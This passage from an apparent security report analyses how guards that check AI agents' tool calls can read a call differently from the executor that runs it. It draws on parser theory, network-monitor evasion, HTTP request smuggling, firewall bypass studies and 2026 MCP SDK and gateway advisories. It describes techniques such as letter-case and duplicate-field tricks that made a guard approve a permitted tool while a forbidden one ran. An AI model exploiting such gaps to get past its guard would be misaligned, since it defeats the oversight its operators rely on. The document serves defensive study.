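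Validators should treat an unrecognised keyword as a comment on the data, which can't cause a rejection. An older validator may therefore skip a newer restriction without reporting it. For example, the strict schema in Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration uses `unevaluatedProperties` to refuse extra fields, but a validator that doesn't support the keyword would let them through. Newer versions of JSON Schema let the designers of a schema language mark a set of keywords as required, and a validator that doesn't support a required set must refuse the schema. This can't help with validators written before the rule existed.

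A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is preparing a formal standard for JSON Schema. In the draft, *JSON Schema*, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) still leave the handling of repeated names undefined and let each validator decide how to interpret a schema that names no version. They also keep the keyword `format`, which can declare that a string is a date or an email address, mainly as a comment that validators may choose to enforce, so two validators could disagree about a malformed date. The draft is a starting point for discussion, and they advise developers not to replace existing versions with it yet.

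### One text, many byte forms

Computers store text as bytes. A character encoding is an agreed mapping between byte values and characters (OpenSSF, *CWE-180*). RFC 8259 requires UTF-8 encoding for JSON sent between separate systems, so the sender and receiver should at least start from the same characters.

JSON adds another layer, because a string can contain a character directly or as an escape, a backslash followed by a code for the character. Each of the six letters in "cancel" can be written in at least two ways, so the word has at least 2⁶ = 64 written forms. A check that searches the raw text for the word finds only the plain form, but the executor parses the JSON and gets "cancel" from every form. Bray warns that programs may wrongly conclude that equal strings differ if they compare them without converting the escapes.

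The general rule is to decode before checking. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the weakness that results from the opposite order. In its example, a program checks that a file path begins with a permitted folder before working out which file the path refers to. Paths can contain steps up to a parent folder, so the file may lie outside the permitted folder. The corrected program works out the file's real location first and checks that location.

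MITRE advises converting input to the application's internal form before checking it, and never decoding the same input twice. Decoding again after the check can produce text that the check never examined. To decode a message fully, a guard must therefore remove the same layers of encoding as the executor, including the second layer of JSON in OpenAI's format. An argument may also contain encoded data, such as an image encoded as text. A schema can declare this encoding, but Dusseault and colleagues treat the declaration as a comment, so an argument can pass validation without anyone decoding or checking its contents.

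Some differences remain after all the escapes are decoded. Unicode, the standard list of characters and their codes, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. These are different strings in JSON, but a database or file system may treat them as the same name. JSON's grammar also permits escapes that don't correspond to a complete character. Bray notes that programs have created these by accident, by cutting a string in the middle of a two-part code, and that receivers may disagree about the string's length or crash.

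### The language-theoretic account

Language-theoretic security is a school of thought that traces many vulnerabilities to how programs recognise their input. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a grammar. The parser must accept the strings in that set and reject all others before the rest of the program acts on the input. Programs that exchange messages must also interpret each message the same way.

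Sassaman and colleagues write M for a message, E for the sender's encoding and D for the receiver's decoding. Communication fails when

D(E(M)) ≠ M.

A guard adds a second receiver for the same message. If the guard decodes the bytes *b* with D₁ and the executor decodes them with D₂, the two disagree when D₁(*b*) ≠ D₂(*b*). In that case, if *b* came from encoding a message M, at least one of them recovered something other than M.

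Sassaman and colleagues find such cases by giving two implementations of a standard the same input and comparing their parse trees, the nested structures that parsers build from a text. They applied this method to the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. Some certificate authorities and browsers used different conventions for where a name ended, so an authority could sign a certificate for one name that a browser would accept as proof of another. The mismatch would disappear if both used the same convention, or if the authority refused names on which the conventions differed.

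This simplest case has two steps, encoding and decoding. Sassaman and colleagues then consider a message that an intermediate program translates into another format before the receiver decodes it. The translation adds a place where the meaning can change. An adapter translates a tool call in the same way.

They are sceptical of monitors that protect a weak program by imitating how it reads its input. The developer has to show that the monitor and the program interpret every input alike, which can be harder than checking the input properly. A guard for tool calls has a purpose even if the executor parses perfectly, because it enforces rules about what the agent may do. But its developer still has to show that the guard and the executor interpret every call alike.

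### When equivalence can be proved

How hard it is to compare two parsers depends on the grammar. Each rule in a context-free grammar replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds the original symbol. Such rules can describe nested structures, such as brackets within brackets. The texts a context-free grammar describes can be recognized by a pushdown automaton, a machine that reads from left to right and stores symbols on a stack, where it can access only the newest one. A deterministic automaton has at most one possible move at each step, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts a text if any sequence of moves succeeds.

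Two grammars G and H are equivalent if they generate the same set of strings, L(G) = L(H). For context-free grammars in general, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every pair. The usual proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936:

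1. Take any program and its input. If it stops, a finite record of snapshots of its memory shows the whole run, with each snapshot following from the one before.
2. Build a grammar G for every string that is *not* a correct record of a run that stops. Context-free rules are powerful enough for this, because a string belongs in the set if it contains a single mistake. A nondeterministic automaton can guess where the mistake is and use its stack to compare the two snapshots on either side. (The record has every second snapshot written backwards, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order.)
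3. Let H generate all strings.
4. If the program never stops, no correct record exists, so G also generates all strings and L(G) = L(H). If it stops, G leaves out the record of that run and the two sets differ.

This proof doesn't apply to deterministic grammars, because a deterministic automaton can't guess where the mistake is. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is decidable whether two such grammars are equivalent.

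In the simpler case of automata without a stack, an algorithm can compare two machines by running them side by side and listing every pair of states they reach together. If one machine has *m* states and the other has *n*, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search ends. The machines differ if and only if it finds a pair in which one accepts and the other rejects. With a stack, the number of combinations is unlimited, and Sénizergues needed a much longer argument.

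A guard's developer might require only that the executor accept every text the guard accepts, which is a weaker condition than equivalence but harder to decide.

| Type of grammar | Do both accept the same texts? | Does one accept everything the other accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (no stack needed) | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free in general | Undecidable | Undecidable |

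Undecidability rules out a general method for deciding whether two context-free grammars are equivalent, but people can still prove that particular pairs are. If two grammars differ, an algorithm that tries all strings in turn will eventually find a string that only one of them generates. If they don't differ, it will run forever, so testing can reveal a disagreement but can't prove that there is none.

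Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly state that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. A grammar is unambiguous if each text has only one parse tree. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a deterministic automaton reading from left to right can't tell when it has reached the middle. A format's designers therefore need a grammar that is deterministic, not just unambiguous.

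### Choosing a message format

Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to choose the simplest language that can carry the necessary messages, and to use a parser no more powerful than that language needs. They warn that including a field that gives the length of another part of the message is enough to make a format too complex for a context-free grammar to describe. JSON does well by this standard because it marks the ends of strings, lists and objects with punctuation, and its grammar is deterministic.

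But the decidability result covers only which texts two parsers accept. Two JSON parsers can accept exactly the same texts and still produce different data from a repeated name or a large number. A good format for tool calls would therefore also give every valid text exactly one meaning. The result is also limited to grammars. Many parsers are handwritten programs, and whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable in general, so Sassaman and colleagues recommend generating parsers automatically from a grammar.

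Two programs can also read the contents of a call differently. A JSON string may hold a database query or a shell command, which has its own grammar and is parsed separately further along the path. Sassaman and colleagues examined tools that check database queries and found that several used a different grammar from the database's, without proof that the two were equivalent. In their PostgreSQL example, a checker treats each byte as one character while the server combines several bytes into one, so the two could disagree about where a quoted string ends. Their own tool, Dejector, avoids this by using PostgreSQL's grammar and its code for splitting queries into words, but as a result each copy of Dejector works with only one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

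Lenient parsing makes it harder for programs to agree on what a message means. Postel's law, a traditional principle of Internet engineering, tells programmers to be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Bray similarly requires programs that write JSON to keep strictly to the grammar but allows parsers to accept extensions to it. TC39's standard is stricter, and under it programs should not accept invalid texts. Tolerance has helped imperfect programs communicate, and the early Internet owed much to it. Sassaman and colleagues object that it makes parsing less consistent, since each program is tolerant in its own way.

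### Whose bug is it?

A parser differential is sometimes a bug in one of the two programs. In the certificate example, Sassaman and colleagues judge that the authority read the name correctly and the browser did not. A JSON parser that failed to decode an escape would also be breaking the standard.

With a repeated name or a very large number, however, both programs may be following the standard and their own documentation. MITRE reserves the term "interaction error" for this kind of fault, in which two components follow their specifications and work correctly on their own but behave incorrectly together. If one of them doesn't follow its specification, the fault is more likely to be misuse of an interface or an interpretation conflict, which MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* defines as one product acting wrongly because it has incorrect information about the state of another. MITRE acknowledges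 that the line is hard to draw when common practice departs from the written standard, or when there is no standard.

One could still hold the guard responsible, since its purpose is to judge what the executor will do. MITRE's catalogue does this for web traffic in *Inconsistent Interpretation of HTTP Requests ('HTTP Request/Response Smuggling')*, which places the weakness in the proxy or firewall that reads a malformed message differently from its destination. This is a reasonable way to decide who fixes the problem, but the guard's developer may not know which executors a customer will connect. The customer may also update either program later, and MITRE lists changed behaviour in a new version as one type of interaction fault. Often only the person who assembles the system can test the two programs together.

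It is unclear how often both programs are correct when they read a message differently. MITRE considers interaction faults under-studied and discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under this category because it is so broad. Analysts who follow that advice will use narrower categories, which makes the total hard to count.

When a developer reports such a mismatch, both suppliers may correctly reply that their parser follows the standard. Either supplier could still fix it by rejecting messages that compliant programs read differently. TC39's standard lets a program impose restrictions beyond the grammar, and Bray lists reporting an error among the existing responses to repeated names. A guard can therefore reject repeated names and whole numbers outside the safe range and still comply with the standard. RFC 8785, a later specification, goes further by prescribing a single way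 to write each JSON value.

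## What did network monitors and web application firewalls teach?

Long before AI agents existed, security tools had to interpret messages the way the receiver would. By 1998, companies were selling monitors that inspected network traffic, and researchers had shown that a monitor and the receiving computer could interpret the same traffic differently. Engineers have since tried rewriting the traffic, filtering it with more rules and replacing the protocol, and each of these remedies has a counterpart for tool calls.

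### Monitors that predict what the receiver does

Computers send data over a network in packets, small pieces that each start with a header of control information. An intrusion detection system copies the packets as they pass, pieces the data together and searches it for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that such a system has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, and that the packets alone don't contain enough information to predict this.

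For example, some packets carry a checksum, a number computed from the contents to reveal damage. Most operating systems discard a packet whose checksum is wrong, but some older ones might accept it. A computer that has run out of memory also discards good packets, and the monitor can't easily detect this.

Ptacek and Newsham named two attacks that use such mismatches. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, so the monitor's copy contains extra data. Most monitors of the time searched for known strings of text, and a few extra letters in the middle of a string were enough to hide it. In an evasion attack, the receiver gets data that the monitor misses. If D₁(*b*) is the monitor's reading of a stream *b* and D₂(*b*) is the receiver's, both attacks make D₁(*b*) ≠ D₂(*b*).

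A third weakness was that the monitors only watched traffic, so it kept flowing if an attacker crashed one. Engineers call this failing open, while a system that fails closed stops the traffic when it breaks down. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial monitors and found each vulnerable to all three kinds of attack. The sample is small, but their main argument applies to any monitor that has to infer a receiver's behaviour from packets alone.

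### Rewriting traffic so that it has one reading

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) separates the causes of these mismatches. Sometimes the monitor's programmers have left out part of a protocol, which they can correct. But even a complete monitor may lack the information to predict how a particular receiver will resolve an ambiguity, or whether a packet will reach that receiver. An attacker may be able to learn both by sending test packets.

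They considered several ways to supply the missing knowledge. Running a monitor on every computer would remove most of the guesswork, but it would lose the main advantage of network monitoring, that a few machines can cover a whole site cheaply. A database of every computer's behaviour would be hard to build, and the monitor would need a model of every operating system and application on the site. A monitor can also follow every possible reading at once, which works if there are only a few. But if each ambiguous packet has two readings, *k* such packets can produce 2ᵏ combinations, so 20 packets could require the monitor to track 1,048,576 versions of one conversation.

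Their own proposal was the traffic normalizer, a machine that sits in the path of the traffic and removes the ambiguities before the monitor reads it. If two copies of the same piece of data arrive with different contents, for example, the normalizer can keep the original and replace the later copy with it. Let R(*b*) be the stream that leaves the normalizer. The aim is that

D₁(R(*b*)) = D₂(R(*b*))

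for every incoming stream *b* and every receiver on the site. Neither the monitor nor the receiver has to change, because both get R(*b*).

A system like OpenAgentFlow cleans up only the guard's copy of a tool call. The original call still runs, and it can be as ambiguous as before. The framework would have to build the executed call from the cleaned-up version to get the benefit of a traffic normalizer.

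Handley and colleagues looked for ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field. For each field, they listed the possible values and their meanings, how an attacker might exploit them, how the normalizer could respond, and what that response would break. They found 73 normalizations and implemented 54 in a program called norm. They recommended applying a safe normalization even when they knew of no attack it would stop, because they might have missed one.

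Their tests included a check that adapter developers could also use. They ran norm on a recording of unusual traffic, then ran it again on the output, expecting no further changes, or R(R(*b*)) = R(*b*). If the second pass changes something, the first pass's output was not normal by the program's own rules.

### What normalizing costs

A normalizer can damage legitimate traffic. Each packet contains a counter, the "time to live", which every router reduces by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so a packet can pass the monitor and still expire before it reaches the receiver. The normalizer can prevent this by raising low counters. But this breaks the diagnostic program traceroute, which deliberately sends packets with low counters to find out which routers they pass. Packets may also circulate forever if the network accidentally routes them in a loop through the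 normalizer.

Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site, but warned that people tend to undervalue a message's original meaning and give it up for short-term convenience. With every check switched on, norm made 112,308 changes to a sample of 100,000 packets from a laboratory's Internet connection. Most were routine, such as raising the counter or clearing a flag.

A normalizer also lacks information it needs if it starts up while other computers are already connected, which Handley and colleagues call the cold start problem. TCP, the protocol that turns packets into a reliable stream, lets two computers agree on settings when they open a connection. One setting is the window scale, which is needed to work out from later packets how much data the receiver will accept. The computers don't send it again, so a normalizer that starts later can't determine which data the receiver will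 discard.

Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way for a restarted normalizer to infer the TCP window scaling factor of a connection that was already open. The normalizer can store the factor permanently, or it can stop computers from using window scaling, which slows down fast connections over long distances. Restarts are routine, and an attacker who keeps a connection open for long enough will probably be connected during one.

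The normalizer's memory is a target. A sender may split a packet into fragments, and the normalizer has to store them until it can reassemble the packet. An attacker can fill that memory by sending fragments of many packets and never completing any. To prevent this, the normalizer can limit the memory for fragments and discard the oldest when it is full. For connections, a normalizer under attack can wait to store anything until a trusted computer inside the site responds.

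Because the normalizer is in the traffic's path, it can fail closed, blocking traffic when it can't do its job. But an attacker who fills its memory may then force it to cut off legitimate users. Handley and colleagues tested the normalizer norm on about 3 million tiny fragments. It processed 86 million bits per second when they shuffled the fragments over stretches of 100, and 41 million when they shuffled them over stretches of 2,000. In the worst case, the normalizer would have to drop traffic selectively.

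A normalizer can't remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark part of its data as urgent, and a setting in the receiving application determines whether that part arrives in line with the rest. Without access to that setting, a normalizer can't determine which interpretation is right. Handley and colleagues expected this to cause little trouble in practice, because the protocols they knew of kept one setting for a whole connection, so a monitor could track both interpretations.

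The developers of the network monitor Suricata later had to deal with the same feature. In *tcp*, a report listed as high severity in the project's bug tracker, Julien describes a way to avoid detection with urgent data. He writes that the standards define urgent data in several ways, that real programs seem to match none of them, and that supporting every case reliably is impossible. He plans for Suricata to remove the urgent marking or drop the packets, which gives up a rarely understood feature so that the remaining traffic has one meaning.

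### Requests with two possible endings

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a similar problem one level up. Large websites often put a proxy in front of their servers, and the proxy sends many visitors' requests over a shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, the requests follow one another with nothing in between, so a program has to know the length of one request to find the start of the next. The protocol has several ways to state that length.

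HTTP request smuggling can occur when the server parses a request as shorter than the proxy does. The server then treats the leftover bytes as the start of another request, although the proxy applied its rules to them only as part of the first. An attacker can choose those bytes, and the server may join them to the next visitor's request.

*HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (Klein, 2020) traces the attack to a 2005 paper by Klein, Chaim Linhart, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin. Few people worked on it for most of the next decade. Régis Leroy took it up again in 2015, and James Kettle's talks in 2019 brought it wider attention. Klein then found new variants in current software and showed that a widely used open-source set of firewall rules offered only rudimentary protection.

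He also explained why one common defence is incomplete. A proxy can rewrite each request so that it specifies only one length before passing it on. Suppose a request goes through proxy P₁, then proxy P₂, then the web server. If P₂ rewrites the request, P₂ and the server agree on where it ends. But P₁ has already processed the original request, and may have placed its end at a different point than P₂ did. If so, P₂ and the server together behave, from P₁'s side, like a single server that misreads the request.

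By the same reasoning, an adapter with perfectly regular output can still interpret a tool call differently from the gateway before it. Each pair of neighbouring programs has to interpret the message that passes between them in the same way, and fixing one connection does not fix the one before it.

Klein's defence strictly validated only the parts of a request that determine its length, its method (such as fetching or submitting data) and its protocol version. He placed this check inside the server's process, where it receives the same bytes as the server. A check that copied packets from the network would have had the weaknesses that Ptacek and Newsham described. He couldn't put the check inside Microsoft's web server because part of that server runs in the operating system's core.

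### Patching the variants or replacing the protocol

Kettle argues in *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (2025) that six years of fixes have hidden request smuggling without removing it. Many firewalls now block the patterns that researchers use to test for the flaw, so a vulnerable website can pass the usual tests even though an attack using a slightly different request may still succeed. He attributes the flaw to HTTP/1.1's weak separation between requests, which turns small parsing bugs into serious vulnerabilities.

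Kettle recommends HTTP/2 between the proxy and the server as the remedy. HTTP/2 is a binary protocol in which each message has one built-in length. Many proxies accept HTTP/2 from the visitor but translate the request into HTTP/1.1 for the server. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because HTTP/1.1 already has more than one way to state the length and the translation adds another.

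Kettle and another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, reported one such disagreement inside the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. It exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover. Kettle infers that Cloudflare sometimes rewrote HTTP/2 requests as HTTP/1.1 for internal use and then converted them back. Cloudflare fixed the fault within hours of the report.

Kettle writes that stricter checking at the proxy would also help, but that companies avoid it because they fear breaking old clients. One cloud provider knowingly left a mismatch in place for this reason, though customers could turn on stricter settings themselves. A company that relies on someone else's proxy therefore inherits its leniency toward old clients.

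One argument for staying with HTTP/1.1 is that it is simpler than HTTP/2 and programmers have had longer to find and fix bugs in its implementations. Kettle accepts that HTTP/2 implementations have bugs too, but says fewer of them are exploitable because a bug can't easily change where a message ends. His evidence, a series of successful attacks on HTTP/1.1 systems, shows that their flaws keep coming back, but it doesn't measure how much safer comparable HTTP/2 systems are.

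Request lengths, repeated names in JSON, and MCP arguments copied into a header share a weakness because a message can contain the same fact twice. A format with only one place for each fact avoids this. Where the format can't change, a receiver can reject any message in which the two copies differ.

### How WAFFLED tested firewalls against web frameworks

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that match its rules for known attacks. The site's web framework (the library its programmers use to receive requests) then parses the remaining requests again. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether firewalls and frameworks parse requests the same way.

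Akhavani and colleagues left the attack text unchanged and varied the structure of the message around it, whereas older ways around a firewall disguise the attack itself. They chose simple attacks that all five firewalls blocked in an ordinary request, so any attack that got through would point to a flaw in the firewall's parsing rather than a gap in its rules. They used a fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of an input, to alter the headers and other parts of the message. The messages used JSON, XML (a text format for structured data) or multipart form data, which lets a web form send several fields and files together.

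A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework then recovered the attack text from it. Most firewalls let through messages they can't parse, so without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, including many that no framework could read.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests. After discarding requests with unnecessary alterations, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 confirmed bypasses, which they sorted by the part of the message that had changed.

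| Format | Bypasses | Classes of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Multipart form data | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Total | 1,207 | 24 |

The total counts bypasses separately for each pair of firewall and framework, so one kind of alteration can appear in it many times. The 24 classes give a better idea of how many different problems there were.

The bypasses worked against four of the five firewalls, although the paper's abstract also counts Amazon's as bypassed. A table marks Amazon's firewall as not bypassed, and the discussion of defences also notes that no bypass succeeded against it. The paper's text gives the number of web frameworks as six, while a table lists seven because it counts the basic HTTP module of Node.js separately. Every framework on the list accepted at least one bypass.

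Akhavani and colleagues take Amazon's result as support for their view that a firewall can prevent these bypasses by parsing correctly. But they don't examine how Amazon's parser works, and several hours of fuzzing can't prove that no bypass exists. They also ran all the firewalls with their default settings as of July 2024, so stricter rules might have given different results.

The researchers checked whether the bypasses would matter on real websites by testing which encodings sites accept for form data. Most sites use a simple encoding that puts all the fields on one line. If a site also accepts multipart data, an attacker can switch to multipart and use the alterations that work there. The researchers collected 100 "forgot password" pages, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and resubmitted the forms in the other encoding with a non-existent email address. More than 90%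 of the sites accepted both encodings.

That percentage comes from at most about 50 websites, all with a password form and no test to keep out automated visitors. The team sent no attacks to these sites, so it measured how often they accept a second encoding, not how often an attacker could get past their firewalls. The result still points to a problem that better parsing alone won't fix, because a firewall has to cover every format the framework will read, and many site owners probably don't know that their framework accepts a format they never chose to use.

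### A normalizer that can't write a bad message

Akhavani and colleagues also built HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that sits in front of the firewall. Its parser comes directly from the grammar in the Internet standards. The proxy rejects any request that breaks the grammar or uses an outdated feature. It copies the necessary parts of a valid request into a data structure and writes a new request from that structure. The structure has no place for optional or outdated parts, so the new request can't contain them and is always well formed.

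They tested the program on 63 bypasses covering all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The program also accepted a collection of valid messages from three other programs' test suites, which suggests that ordinary requests would still get through.

The abstract describes this as success against all the bypass attempts in the paper, but HTTP-Normalizer handles only multipart data, so the test left out the other 856 bypasses, which used JSON or XML. Akhavani and colleagues saw no need to run the fuzzer against the normalizer, because the firewall would block any request that wasn't already a known bypass. That holds for the original requests, but a rewritten request is a new message that the firewall may not have parsed before. The researchers describe the program as a demonstration and give no measurements of its speed.

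Even so, the results support rejecting malformed messages rather than repairing them. The program handled most of the requests in the sample by rejecting them, which required no guess about what the sender meant.

### What carries over to tool calls

A guard's developer needs to know the grammar that the executor accepts, including any undocumented formats and extensions. WAFFLED's method could help find them. The developer could put a harmless value in a call, vary the structure around it, and compare what the guard and the executor each extract. Like Akhavani and colleagues, the developer would count only the calls that the executor can parse, because a call it can't parse does no harm.

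When the guard finds a call with two possible readings, rejecting it is usually better than choosing one. If a message contained two reservation numbers and a normalizer kept only the last, the guard and the executor would agree, but the agent might still cancel a trip the customer wanted to keep.

Handley and colleagues sometimes preferred to repair packets rather than discard them. One bit in the packet header must be zero, and they chose to reset it when it wasn't. If a later version of the protocol gave the bit a purpose, connections would keep working without the new feature, whereas discarding the packets would break them. A strict guard causes a similar problem when a tool gains a new argument, because it refuses calls that use the argument until someone updates the guard's schema. For a call that spends money or deletes data, a short interruption is usually less risky than running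 a repaired call.

The guard and its adapters also need protection. A very large or deeply nested argument can exhaust a parser's memory, so the guard should limit argument size and nesting depth and deny any call that exceeds either limit. But someone who can trigger these limits can stop the agent from working.

Guards that remember earlier events also have a cold start problem. If a guard restarts mid-session, it may lose the record of an approval and block a legitimate action, or lose the record of a denial and allow a second attempt. Keeping the record on disk solves this, much as permanent storage would have let a normalizer recover the settings of open connections.

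### Where the comparison fails

With default settings, a firewall for a public website can apply the general standards for web requests, but it has no list of the fields that each page accepts. A tool's schema gives the guard such a list. The guard can also refuse calls to any tool for which it has no definition, while a web firewall normally forwards any request that matches none of its rules.

Declared argument types help less than they seem to, because validation happens after parsing and a string may contain a command or query with its own grammar. A network monitor has to parse a modest number of published protocols, but every new tool can define its own rules for what an argument means.

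Another difference is that an agent's operator often controls the receiving program. The owner of a website can't update its visitors' browsers, and the makers of network monitors couldn't change the computers they watched. An airline that runs its own agent can often choose the framework, the guard and the tool server. It can use the same parser in all of them and update them on the same day, or parse each call once and give the result to both the guard and the executor. It can also place the guard next to the executor, which Handley and colleagues ruled out for network monitoring because a large site had too many computers. The airline loses this advantage when the tool runs at the model's provider or on another company's MCP server.

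Someone attacking an agent also controls less of the input. In WAFFLED, the fuzzer controlled almost every byte of the request. An attacker who works through a web page or an email has to get the model to write the call, and the provider's software and the framework then build the message around the model's text. Serializing an object in memory produces valid JSON, so an outsider has little influence over the headers, brackets and field boundaries that the fuzzer altered.

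That protection is weaker for the arguments, which OpenAI's format delivers as unparsed text. Serialization preserves the characters of any file path or command inside them, so the program that interprets it receives what the model wrote. The model can also produce an odd command by mistake, without any attacker.

Companies that run websites hesitate to reject malformed requests because old browsers can't correct them, so the sites would lose visitors. A model can correct a rejected tool call, usually in one more attempt, so an agent's operator can be stricter.

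## Which defects in agent software have been published, and how serious are they?

In 2026, three public advisories described defects that could let agent software act on a different tool call from the one a guard had checked. Two concern a library for building MCP programs, and the third a gateway. The maintainers have fixed all three. Assessors have rated the defects from low to critical, partly because the harm depends on which other programs the call passes through.

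### A library that ignored letter case

The MCP project publishes a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, for programs written in the Go language. Before version 1.3.1, the SDK read messages with Go's standard JSON decoder, which ignores letter case in field names, although JSON-RPC requires an exact match. This defect is CVE-2026-27896. According to MITRE's official record, *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), a malicious program on an MCP connection could send field names in nonstandard case, and the SDK would silently accept them.

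A guard that looked for the exact names might not recognise a field that the SDK then used. MCP SDKs for some other languages would have rejected the same messages, according to OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software vulnerabilities. The SDK did not follow the protocol, which had settled this question but not how to handle repeated names in JSON.

Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported the defect. The maintainers replaced the decoder with one from another open-source library, and the advisory appeared on 26 February 2026. Products that contain the library must adopt the new version to get the fix. Red Hat, a software company, lists eleven packages across four of its products as affected. As a stopgap, it suggests enforcing exact names before the SDK processes a message, or blocking nonstandard names at the edge of the network.

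### Repairing one disagreement at a time

The new decoder handled letter case correctly but ignored a certain invisible character at the end of a field name, so a nonstandard field could override the value of the standard one. Lacerenza reported this too, and OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) followed on 19 March, 21 days after the first advisory. The decoder's maintainers fixed the defect, and the SDK adopted the fixed version in release 1.4.1.

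For a field *s*, let M(*s*) be the set of names that a decoder accepts as *s*. The protocol requires

M(*s*) = {*s*}.

With the original decoder, M(*s*) also contained every capitalization of the name, and some variants in which a special character replaced an ordinary letter. The replacement decoder excluded all of these but let in others, so M(*s*) still had more than one member. Testing the replacement with the messages from the original bug report would not have revealed this, because the SDK would have rejected them all. Comparing names one character code at a time, as Bray recommends, meets the requirement without anyone having to think of every possible variant.

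Replacing a parser to fix one behaviour also changes others, because the new parser has its own way of handling repeated names, large numbers and everything else that JSON leaves open. The replacement can even create a disagreement between a guard and a tool server that previously read messages alike. For example, if both ignored letter case in the same way, correcting only one would make them read some messages differently. An operator therefore has to retest the two together after either one changes, even if the change is a security fix.

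### A gateway that rewrote the call

Envoy AI Gateway is an open-source program that can route agents' MCP messages to tool servers. Before version 0.6.0, it parsed incoming messages with the Go SDK and processed their contents with another JSON library, which also ignored letter case by default. It then wrote a new message from the result. GCVE's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026), which reproduces the full advisory of 19 May, traces the defect to the gateway accepting values from fields with nonstandard names but always writing them under the standard names.

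Suppose a guard earlier on the path decodes the bytes *b* with D₁ and approves the result, D₁(*b*). The gateway then decodes *b* with D₂, re-encodes the result with E, and sends E(D₂(*b*)) to the tool server, which reads it as D₂(*b*). If D₁(*b*) ≠ D₂(*b*), the server runs a call that the guard never checked. Without the gateway, a server that followed the protocol as strictly as the guard would have run D₁(*b*), the call the guard approved.

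This is the clearest published case of a normalization layer creating the problem. The guard and the tool server both followed the protocol, and the message that reached the server was valid and unambiguous. The nonstandard field would have had no effect if the gateway had forwarded the original bytes.

Handley and colleagues tested their traffic normalizer by running it on its own output, but that test would have missed the gateway's defect. The gateway's output contained only standard names, so it would have passed, apart from the prefix it removes from tool names for routing. A better test compares how a message decodes before and after the gateway rewrites it. If D is a decoder that follows the protocol exactly and R is the gateway's rewriting, then D(R(*b*)) should equal D(*b*) for every message *b* the gateway accepts, except for changes it makes on purpose.

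Doyensec demonstrated the defect on a test system with a strict guard in front of the gateway. The guard blocked an explicit request for a forbidden tool. When the request was ambiguous, the guard approved it and logged a call to a permitted tool, but the server ran the forbidden one. The same code handled requests for stored prompts and data, so the defect affected those too.

Doyensec held the SDK ultimately responsible for the first part of the fault. But the gateway's other JSON library behaved the same way, so updating the SDK alone would probably not have been enough. Doyensec recommended matching names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and forwarding the original bytes unless a change is necessary. It also said that any normalization should be "lossless and strictly validated". Envoy AI Gateway (2026) has since moved to a stable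 1.x series, and version 1.1.0 was released on 21 August.

### Other ways a gateway's view can be wrong

*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three such defects with causes other than letter case, in a different open-source gateway. All three have since been fixed.

Agentgateway can translate an MCP call into a web request for an existing service. Before version 0.12.0, tool arguments could change parts of that request outside their own fields, such as its path or headers. Another researcher had found the same fault in four gateways written in different programming languages. Version 0.12.0 encodes the arguments so that they stay in their fields, and accepts only headers that the service's description declares. No later program could have recovered the intended fields from the finished request, as with the argument boundaries that CATP's adapter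 lost.

In another defect, agentgateway saved memory by giving its security rules only the first part of a long message, but it forwarded the whole message, and the rules could not detect the truncation. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the complete message fails to evaluate if the message is too long. The call may still go through, because a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate rejects nothing. The documentation advises administrators to use "allow" or "require" rules where a failed check must stop the call.

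Guan also found that agentgateway could apply one route's access rules to a call while sending it over a connection that belonged to another route. The guard read the call correctly but checked it against the rules for the wrong destination. Version 1.4.0 stores the destination with each session and rejects mismatches. This defect can't occur in the July 2026 version of MCP, which has no protocol sessions, but the translation and inspection defects still could.

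Shell command parsers raise the same issue. The security company Adversa AI surveyed open-source agents and found that most of their command filters could misjudge what the shell would run, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) showed that when parsers disagree, the executed call can differ from the approved one, mostly when an attacker controls a component on the path or a tool server.

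### Where the severity scores come from

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. GitHub, which hosts the SDK's code, scored the letter-case defect 7.0 under CVSS version 4.0, and the follow-up 8.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US government's entry for the letter-case defect, lists only GitHub's score. The commonly quoted 3.7 for the gateway comes from version 3.1, so it isn't directly comparable with the SDK's 7.0.

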